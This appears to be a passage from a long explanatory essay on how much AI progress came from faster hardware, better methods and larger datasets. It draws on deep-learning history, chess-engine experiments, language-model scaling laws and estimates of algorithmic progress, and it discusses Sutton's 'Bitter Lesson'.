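The "plain" networks of Cireşan and colleagues already avoided vanishing gradients, judging by their published settings. Their units used a scaled version of another S-shaped curve, with a slope of about 1.14 at the centre instead of the sigmoid's 0.25. The starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, with a typical size of about 0.029. When a unit adds up 1,000 inputs with random weights, many contributions cancel, so the total is about √1,000, or 31.6, times as large as a typical contribution. The signal therefore changes by a factor of 31.6 × 0.029 × 1.14, or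 about 1.04, per layer at the start of training, and would cross nine layers of 1,000 units almost intact. With sigmoids and the same weights, the factor would have been about 0.23, leaving around two millionths of the signal after nine layers.

The 2010 experiment used a faster machine and also changed the 1986 method. Cireşan and colleagues took their activation function from a 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues and their image warping from a 2003 paper. The GPU was the largest change, but someone who had run the same experiment with sigmoids would probably have concluded that deep networks don't work.

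### Hinton's list, and AlexNet

Hinton's slides, from around 2015, include his own explanation of what had been wrong with backpropagation in 1986. He wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" about why it had failed, and listed four real reasons:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers initialised the weights in "a stupid way".
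4. They used the wrong type of non-linearity (the function inside each unit, such as the sigmoid).

The anonymous researcher named the first two, and the last two are methods. Counting two against two would be misleading, because some items take far longer to fix than others. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes twenty to thirty years, and nobody could have bought that much computing power in 1986 at a reasonable price. The third and fourth items would have taken an afternoon to fix, if anyone had known about them.

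In 1990, nobody knew why deep networks failed, partly because of the hardware. A failure had at least four possible causes, and fixing one would often have changed little while the others remained. A researcher who tried better starting weights on a network that was too small, with too little data, could easily see no benefit and move on. According to Hinton, machine-learning researchers had largely given up on backpropagation by the 1990s because it did not seem able to make good use of several hidden layers.

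AlexNet corrected all four at once. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as an error if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4 percent. The next best team, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.1 percent, and teams from Oxford, Amsterdam and the French research institute INRIA had between 26.9 and 29.5 percent. These teams used complicated systems largely designed by hand, and the small gaps between them suggest that the approach had reached its limits.

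AlexNet was a convolutional network with seven hidden layers. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detector at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer separate weights. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced that design in 1979, and LeCun's digit reader used it with backpropagation in 1989. The new parts were mainly the GPUs with Krizhevsky's fast code, the very large dataset, rectified linear units and dropout. We can't tell from the competition results how much each part contributed, because the team entered a single system that combined them. Schmidhuber's group had already won contests in recognizing Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011 with a similar GPU-trained network, which suggests that the combination of GPUs and convolution would have broken through at about this time even without AlexNet.

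### The 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

Few experiments separate the effects of better methods from those of faster computers, but the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran one in 2022. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader, which was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, then tried to improve it with methods developed in the following 33 years. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's version took about 90 seconds on a fanless laptop, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

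He kept the network small throughout, and made the changes in the order shown.

| Version | Test error | Digits misread, of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, as reported in 1989 | 5.00% | 102 |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 4.09% | 82 |
| With a modern error measure | 4.38% | 87 |
| Also with a modern optimiser | 3.59% | 72 |
| Also with training images shifted by up to one pixel, and longer training | 2.19% | 43 |
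| Also with dropout and rectified linear units, and still longer training | 1.59% | 32 |
| Reconstruction with about seven times as much data | 2.74% | 54 |
| All the modern methods and about seven times as much data | 1.25% | 24 |

Modern methods removed about 60 percent of the errors with the same 7,291 images, while seven times as much data without those methods removed about a third. On its face, this counts against the anonymous researcher's view, since better ideas helped more than extra data on a network that a 1989 workstation could have run.

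The result is less clear when the steps are examined separately, because the modern methods worked partly by using more compute and stretching the data. Of the 50 errors they eliminated, 29 went when Karpathy shifted the images, which imitates a larger dataset. He also had to train for longer, and the final version would have needed almost twelve days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. He could not use the original images, which seem to no longer exist, so he substituted shrunken MNIST digits. He also tested each change on the same 2,007 images, so the final figure probably overstates the benefit of the modern methods slightly.

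The experiment also can't show what hardware contributed, because Karpathy deliberately kept the network at its old size. A computer 3,000 times as fast makes it practical to train a larger network and run more experiments, but it doesn't make the same network more accurate. A researcher using the workstation without a break could have trained the original network about 120 times in a year, and Karpathy's laptop could do the same in three hours. He ran out of easy improvements after the first few, and concluded that someone who took all his knowledge back to 1989 would soon have been stuck without a bigger computer.

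One of Karpathy's side results helps explain why good ideas went unused. Fukushima described rectified linear units in 1969, more than forty years before AlexNet made them standard. But when Karpathy added them to the 1989 network without any other change, they brought no substantial gain, so someone who tried them in 1989 would have had no reason to keep them. Residual connections and normalisation also mostly help to stabilise training in much larger networks. The value of these ideas became clear only in large networks, and in that sense they depended on better hardware.

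Dropout and shifted images, by contrast, helped at the old size. In 1990, Stephen Hanson published a method related to dropout that also added randomness to training. Researchers of that period could have used such methods on their existing machines, with longer training runs, but mostly did not.

### Modern machines in the 1950s

The anonymous researcher estimated that, with modern computers and data, the field of the mid-1950s would have needed ten to twenty years to catch up with 2017. Researchers at the time already had the chain rule, a mathematical model of the neuron from 1943, and a procedure from 1951 for improving a system in small steps, using one random example at a time. Programs still train neural networks this way.

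They lacked backpropagation, convolution, good initialisation, rectified linear units, dropout, normalisation, residual connections and a workable memory for networks that process sequences. They also lacked software. Fortran, the first widely used high-level programming language, came out in 1957. Even in 2006, according to Cireşan and colleagues, a researcher could program a GPU only by translating the problem into a series of graphics operations. If "hardware" means bare chips, they would spend some of the ten to twenty years learning to program them.

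The most important question is whether researchers with faster computers would soon have found backpropagation. The number of people who did find it is some evidence that they would have. Linnainmaa, Werbos, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun all arrived at some version between 1970 and the mid-1980s, mostly without knowing of one another, and control theorists had come close before them. This suggests that finding it did not take a rare genius.

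But Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, tried to solve this problem and failed. By 1962 he had described units with smooth outputs, networks with loops and a form of residual connection. He wanted to train both layers of a two-layer network and wrote of "back-propagating" errors, but he sent them back by improvised rules and never used slopes. *backstory of backpropagation* offers six guesses about why he and his contemporaries missed the solution, with bad luck as the most likely. The second is that they thought real neurons were all-or-nothing and built their artificial ones to match. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so there is nothing to send backwards.

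Only one of the six guesses has much to do with hardware. It is that early researchers distrusted gradient descent, which reduces a network's error in small steps, because it might get stuck where every small step makes things worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere. With cheap compute and data, they would have found that in large networks the places where it gets stuck tend to be nearly as good as the best solution. The other guesses concern habits of thought, such as the wish to keep up with digital computers, which work in zeros and ones. More hardware might have weakened these habits, but not necessarily quickly.

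A modern machine would have let early researchers do without backpropagation for a while. Nudging each weight separately takes around 3,250 times as much computation as backpropagation for a network the size of LeCun's in 1989, but Karpathy's laptop was about 3,000 times as fast as LeCun's workstation, so the two factors nearly cancel. A researcher in 1955 with such a laptop and smooth units, but no knowledge of backpropagation, could have trained the digit reader in three or four days, about as long as LeCun needed with backpropagation. All-or-nothing units would have failed with this method too, but a few days of failed runs would have been a good reason to try something else. Once people had seen a multi-layer network read handwriting, they would have had strong reason to look for a faster method, and engineers in control theory could have supplied most of it.

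The brute-force approach is too slow for larger networks. The best network of Cireşan and colleagues had 12.1 million weights, and training it by nudging each weight separately on the same GPU would have taken about 50,000 years. Networks that large therefore needed backpropagation, but the early researchers could have got far enough without it to learn that it was worth having.

Several of the other missing ideas, such as starting weights, the function inside each unit, dropout and image shifting, are settings that people find by trial and error. They would probably have come quickly, because someone who can run hundreds of experiments a day will stumble on most of them. Residual connections also support this view, since researchers began training deep networks on GPUs around 2010 and by 2015 had run into the limits of depth and found a way past them. Convolution was less of an obstacle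 than it may seem, because Cireşan and colleagues set their record without it. A good sequence memory is more intricate, so it is harder to guess how long researchers in the 1950s would have needed to design one.

Seven years passed between the 2010 GPU result and Kaufman's conversation. If the researchers of the 1950s had spent three to eight years on software and backpropagation and then matched the pace of 2010 to 2017, they would have needed ten to fifteen years in all, which is within the anonymous researcher's range. The pace is the weakest assumption, because the field of the 1950s was so small. The estimate is believable if the new machines had quickly attracted many more researchers, but otherwise it is too short.

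The claim is also easier to believe about AI as it stood in 2017 than it would be about AI today. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in June of that year, a month before Kaufman's conversation. Earlier language systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, so its training makes much fuller use of a GPU's parallel circuits. By the time of Sutskever's interview, transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most work on language. The "2017 state" includes image recognition, machine translation and AlphaGo, but almost nothing that grew out of the transformer. Even if the anonymous researcher is right about 1955 to 2017, we can't infer how soon the same people would have invented the transformer.

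Researchers in 1989 might have invented the transformer and discarded it. Karpathy tested a miniature transformer on the handwritten digits used to train LeCun's 1989 network. It had about as many weights and operations as LeCun's network but did worse.

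## How much of the measured progress comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

By the usual estimates, about 60 percent of the measured progress in the largest language models comes from growing compute and about 40 percent from better methods. Other reasonable measurements put compute's share anywhere from about 40 to about 90 percent. Some of this spread is due to poor data. Much of the rest arises because the most valuable new methods bring their largest gains only on large computers, so any division of those gains between compute and methods is partly arbitrary.

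Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit reader changed the methods but kept the network small. A fair comparison also has to vary the compute, which is easiest to do in chess.

### Old programs on new computers, new programs on old ones

Chess programs have a long history and a common measure of strength, the Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicts how likely each side is to win, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 percent. Old programs still run on new machines, and an experimenter can imitate an old machine by limiting a new program to fewer positions per move.

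In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs without a neural network, play 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. Hippke then matched the number of positions it examined to the speed of historical computers. Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop computer from 1994 ran at 70 million. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 specialized chess chips. At most, the better program was worth 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrank on the slowest machines, because a computer that can examine very few positions plays badly with any program.

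The reverse test is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast over those eight years, while Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Hardware therefore contributed three doublings and methods five, which makes hardware's share three-eighths of the progress.

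Hippke estimates that hardware accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the progress in computer chess. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much compute raised its rating by 189 points. That is about 50 percent of the 379-point gap it had to close on a rating list that covers many programs, but about 30 percent of the 631-point gap measured when versions of Stockfish played one another. All the games were very short, and Hippke assumed that the result would also hold for longer ones.

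Some of the 32 comes from compute that the experiment doesn't count. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network to help judge positions, and training that network took compute. The experiment counts only the compute used during play, so gains from that training count as better methods. Stockfish 8 had no such network, so the 2020 experiment separates compute from methods more clearly.

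*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), by Paul Christiano, distinguishes three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers in 2021 tuned their engines for the machines of 2021, and a 1990s program looks worse at a modern level of play than at the level its programmers were aiming for. Returns to compute also diminish. According to a commenter on the post, doubling compute adds about 300 rating points on a very slow machine but only about 30 after some ten doublings. An old program on a modern computer therefore reaches the standard of 1995 easily but may never reach the standard of 2021. As a result, hardware looks more important relative to methods when progress is measured at the 1995 standard than when it is measured at the 2021 standard.

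### Compute and performance in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) used data on systems in five fields to calculate how much of the variation in performance is associated with variation in compute.

| Field | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
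| Go, since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Performance rises by a constant amount each time compute grows tenfold. Steady progress therefore needs exponential growth in compute, which these fields had for decades.

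These percentages measure how much of the variation in performance compute statistically explains, not how much of the improvement it caused. Suppose compute grows tenfold every decade and each tenfold increase adds 100 Elo points, while better methods steadily add another 100 points per decade. Programs then gain 200 points for every tenfold increase in compute, in a perfectly straight line. Compute "explains" 100 percent of the variation, although it caused only half of the improvement. Compute's percentage likewise includes the effect of anything else that improves steadily alongside it.

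Thompson and colleagues argue that more compute caused the progress, citing experiments within the fields. American government forecasters, for instance, test whether a forecast improves when the calculation runs longer. Such tests show that compute helps, but they don't rule out that methods improved at the same time, and Thompson and colleagues count the algorithm changes needed to use the extra compute as part of its effect. In chess, the Deep Blue team expected a tenfold faster machine to gain 200 rating points, while the historical record shows a gain of 242 for a tenfold increase in compute. About a sixth of the apparent effect of compute in chess may therefore come from methods that improved along with it.

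Go fits the trend line much less well. One likely reason is that Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by exploring many continuations and spending most effort on those that look best, brought a sudden improvement in 2006. Thompson and colleagues' method can detect sudden advances like this much better than gradual ones, because sudden advances show up as departures from the trend.

### The scaling laws of language models

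For language models, researchers can predict performance from a formula. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next one. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this scaling law in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss. Lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the weights of the network.
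- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and α determine how much error comes from the limited size of the model, and how fast it falls as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and backpropagation takes about four.

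Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, α at 0.34, B at 410.7 and β at 0.28. With these values, the model's limited size adds 0.08 to the loss and the limited data add 0.16, for a total loss of about 1.94. Other researchers have since refitted the formula and obtained different constants, so the example is a better guide to the calculation than to the exact loss.

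If the model were four times as large and trained on a quarter of the data, the compute would stay the same but the loss would rise from 1.94 to about 1.98. Getting back to 1.94 with the same lopsided proportions would take about 3.3 times as much compute. Using the right proportions therefore cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3 in this example, and it takes no extra compute once somebody has worked them out.

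Researchers had to work out how to balance model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law and recommended that a laboratory with ten times as much compute make its model about 5.5 times as large but use only about 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, did better than a DeepMind model four times its size trained with about the same compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and one fixed setting in the training schedule. Laboratories therefore trained unbalanced models partly because the experiments behind the 2020 rule were too small.

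### Effective compute

The factor of 3.3 is an example of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. A balanced run with 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP has an effective compute of about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is how much the lopsided recipe would need to perform as well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "software progress" instead, because better training data also reduce the compute needed, and most estimates can't separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

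Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes two ways to estimate the gain from better methods. One is to pick a level of performance, find the least compute any model used to reach it at each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. The other is to assume a formula that links compute, date and performance, and fit it to many models at once.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaces model size (N) and amount of training data (D) with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the date. A model from 2020 with a billion parameters then behaves like a somewhat larger model from 2015. The fitted growth rates imply that better methods reduced the compute required for a given level of performance by about a factor of 3 per year, or by half every eight months.

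This approach can confuse better methods with scale, because newer models were also larger and trained on more data. If the fit underestimates the benefit of data, it overestimates the yearly gain from better methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compared the fitted benefit of more data with experiments that held the methods fixed, and found signs that the fitted benefit was too low. Whitfill's first estimate was that this overstates the exponential growth rate by a factor of about nine, and correcting for it would reduce a gain of 3 times per year to 1.13 times, or 13 percent. The correction is rough, and the bias could in principle run the other way, since firms with the most data may also have the best methods.

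The oldest well-known estimate of gains from better methods is in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 open-source image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. They warned that this may greatly understate progress, because it leaves out everything that AlexNet could not do at all. For a task that old methods could not solve with any practical amount of compute, the saving is too large for the figure to be meaningful.

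Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the share of progress credited to methods depends on the chosen performance target, even without entirely new abilities. Methods look minor when the target is easy, because early models could reach it with somewhat more compute. They account for nearly all the measured progress when the target is hard, because early models might have needed almost any amount of compute to reach it. The same problem arose with Hippke's chess programs.

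### Three times a year, or sixty?

Estimates from late 2025 are much higher than the earlier ones by Ho and colleagues. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", published that December by Epoch AI researchers, again with Ho as lead author, puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Its main method gave a factor of 6 per year, and two others gave 10 and 20.

The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team released *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The team grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with record-low compute. Compute fell by a factor of 16 per year on the median line, and by a factor of 57 per year in a weighted average of the lines.

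| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Depends on the target |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models fitted to one formula, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95% interval, recalculated later) |
| "Rosetta Stone", 2025 | Recent models on a common scale | 6× (other methods: 10×, 20×) | 2–50× for the main method |
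| MIRI | Least compute to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16–57× | 2–200× (80% interval around the team's overall guess of 20×) |

The MIRI estimate concerns "catch-up", the speed at which others can repeat a result with less compute once somebody has achieved it. Followers know that the result is possible, and they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation also hides some of the compute involved. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, without which DistilBERT could not exist. A laboratory that wants to build the best model in the world can't save compute this way, because it has no better model to copy from.

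The results for single scores also vary widely, from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 per year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called this a sign that the method was unreliable and blamed two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing them lowered the average only to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The estimate may still be too high, because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But the critic also thought that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one score would fall by a factor of about 13 over the following year.

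Several estimates near 3 or 4 agree with the lower figure, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they are different kinds of estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. Epoch's eight-month halving time is for training compute, and Amodei's figure of about 4 times a year is one executive's guess. Gundlach and colleagues derived their factor of 3 from what it costs to use a model, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

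Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. This estimate includes training after the main run, such as the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Older estimates mostly left that training out.

### From a rate to a share

Turning these rates into shares also requires the growth rate of compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold per year. Effective compute is the product of compute and the efficiency of methods, so each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of the combined factor. If methods add a factor of 3 per year, compute accounts for log 5 / (log 5 + log 3), or 59 percent.

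The longer record is similar. According to figures that Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues, methods improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute therefore accounts for 62 percent of the combined gain. Using Epoch's factor of 10 per year for methods would lower that share to 41 percent, while Whitfill's rough correction would raise it to 93 percent. The anonymous researcher's "almost entirely" fits only the top of this range, and compute was only one of the two things the researcher credited. Some of the gain that these estimates attribute to methods comes from better data.

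The strongest recent evidence that most of the measured progress comes from compute is in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They collected the training compute of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, along with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of the difference in scores came from compute, progress shared by the whole field, advantages of particular companies, and peculiarities of individual models. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the difference. Shared progress over the period was worth as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used to train the top model grew 5,000-fold.

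The factor of 5,000 is suspiciously large, because fivefold growth a year gives only a factor of 25 over two years. The difference is at least partly due to the top model in the first part of the data being Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. The measured frontier therefore starts below the real one, and it ends with GPT-4.5, a very large model whose training compute OpenAI did not publish. If compute had grown by a factor of 25 and shared progress had contributed a factor of 7.5, compute's share would be 62 percent, close to the other estimates.

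Mertens and colleagues found a different pattern below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed for a score of 15 percent on the test (after a correction for guessing) fell by a factor of 50. Within a single company, one model could use compute more than 40 times as efficiently as another. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the differences in performance. What drives a company's progress therefore depends on whether it wants the best model or a cheap, adequate one.

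### Methods that pay off only at scale

A gain of 10 times per year would compound to a factor of about a million over the nearly six years between GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe judging by the designs alone, since both models are transformers and the differences between them look modest. Gundlach and colleagues were similarly puzzled by the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, and tried to find out where it came from.

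Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments in which a researcher removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how much worse it gets. Using small transformers, they tested changes such as a new activation function, a different way to encode the position of words, and a better optimiser. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. For the step from an older network to a modern transformer, multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient because the improvements overlap. Even after they added generous estimates for things they had not tested, including better data, the total stayed below 100, leaving a gap of at least a factor of 290.

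They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the most common type of recurrent network before 2017, at several sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Suppose an old design and a new one perform equally well at some starting scale, but each halving of the error takes 100 times as much compute with the old design and only 50 times as much with the new one. After one halving, the new design needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same error. After two halvings it needs a quarter as much, and after ten about a thousandth. Someone measuring "algorithmic progress" as researchers scale up would record a steady exponential gain, even though nobody had invented anything after the new design.

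Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and data gave 3.7-fold, and everything else together gave 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, only a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000-fold estimate of Ho and colleagues. The first two gains depend on the size of the training budget, and they account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would imply.

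The evidence for this is direct but limited. The LSTM experiments stayed below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying their results to 2023 means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, which turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the estimate. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, which might do better with the same effort. Ho and colleagues had also tested whether the slopes of the scaling law changed over time, and concluded that the effect was negligible. But their models came from many laboratories and grew larger every year, so it is hard to separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size. Even a small controlled comparison of two designs is better evidence about the slopes.

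### Why the split is partly arbitrary

If the gain from methods depends on scale, their share of progress depends on whether methods or compute is counted first. One example starts with an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and ends with a modern transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the new methods are counted first, they are worth a factor of about 8 at the small scale, and the increase in compute gets credit for everything that follows, so methods receive roughly a tenth of the total. If compute is counted first, the same methods are worth a factor of 3,360 and receive a third, even though the starting point, end point and inventions are identical. Mertens and colleagues use a version of averaging the two answers for their breakdown across models, but the average is a convention and does not reveal a true share.

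The measured rate of progress in methods also depends on the model used for comparison. Modern systems often use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of such a transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent per year, only because laboratories train larger models. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so that comparison shows no yearly progress.

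Researchers also need compute to find good methods. With small machines they may discard a good one, as Karpathy's miniature transformer suggests. They also often favor methods that later fail at large scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good only at small scale. A laboratory can avoid both mistakes only with large test runs. The case for the anonymous researcher's view is therefore stronger than the 60 percent figure alone would make it, because part of the other 40 percent also required the hardware.

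Methods might keep improving even if compute stopped growing. The usual economic model treats capability as training compute multiplied by the quality of methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this model because of Gundlach and colleagues' result, which it calls conclusive, although experiments with such small networks are too limited to justify that word. It then considers an extreme alternative in which better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them, so that progress with fixed compute eventually ends. But it also offers another explanation for the historical pattern, which is that laboratories were buying larger computers every year and may have looked for methods that suited large computers. With fixed budgets, they might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as universities already do to some extent.

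Nobody has run that experiment at the frontier, and historical data can't replace it because compute grew throughout. Some models don't address the question. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for instance, uses a single multiplier for methods and data, on the grounds that steeper slopes would only rescale one of its growth rates. That simplification may be harmless while compute keeps growing, but it would matter if compute stopped growing.

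### The Bitter Lesson

In his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had made the same mistake for seventy years. They built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off. Once computers were fast enough, programs that relied on search or learning did better. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advised researchers to work on general methods that keep improving as compute grows.

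Sutton's essay is about which ideas last, and search and learning are themselves ideas. The transformer fits this argument well, since it makes fewer assumptions about how text works than a recurrent network and gains more from additional compute. People often quote the essay as if it said that ideas hardly matter. Hippke took it to mean that compute is worth orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less, but Sutton gave no such figures, and the chess experiments would refute them.

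The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He argued that convolutional networks, a standard example of the success of learning, work well because people built in the knowledge that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. Human ingenuity had moved from designing the features to designing the network. He also objected to the money and energy the approach required at a time when Moore's law was slowing down.

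The 2010 digit-recognition record set by Cireşan and colleagues counts partly against Brooks's argument, because their network didn't use convolution. But they still used human knowledge about the problem, which they put into the data instead of the network by warping the training images.

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, also replied to Sutton, pointing out that compute is of little use without data to learn from. A general method can discover the structure of a problem by itself when examples are plentiful, but a system needs some built-in understanding of how the world works when they are scarce or when the future will differ from the past. This limits Sutton's lesson to certain problems, and internet text is one of the best cases for it.

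The hardest question to settle is how long "eventually" may take. Stockfish improved for years through many small, chess-specific refinements before its developers added a neural network in 2020, and those refinements helped as much as a great deal of extra hardware would have. A defender of Sutton can answer that the network won in the end, and that learned systems will also overtake any hand-built system still ahead today. This makes the lesson hard to refute, but it gives little help to a researcher choosing a method for the next three years.

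## How much does progress depend on data?

Progress depends heavily on data, but data has rarely been the only thing missing, and researchers have usually obtained it with money, compute or a new idea. The main exception is text that people posted online for their own purposes, which AI companies could gather cheaply. But if the trend up to 2024 continues, the largest training runs will need nearly all of that text by about 2028.

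Some researchers rank data above everything else. They argue that the methods behind a breakthrough are usually old, and that the breakthrough comes when somebody collects the right examples.

### Old algorithms and young datasets

When the online magazine Edge asked for the most interesting recent scientific news, the American scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross answered that datasets might be the key limit on the development of human-level AI (Quanto, 2016, *Datasets Over Algorithms*). His full essay on Edge, also titled *Datasets Over Algorithms*, lists six famous advances and gives the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each.

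| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under a year |
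| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Over 50 Atari games, 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that focusing on datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times as fast as working on algorithms alone.

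Six cases are a small sample, and he chose them in hindsight from successes. A fair test would also count the datasets that didn't lead to advances and the advances that needed no new dataset, such as the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search in computer Go in 2006.

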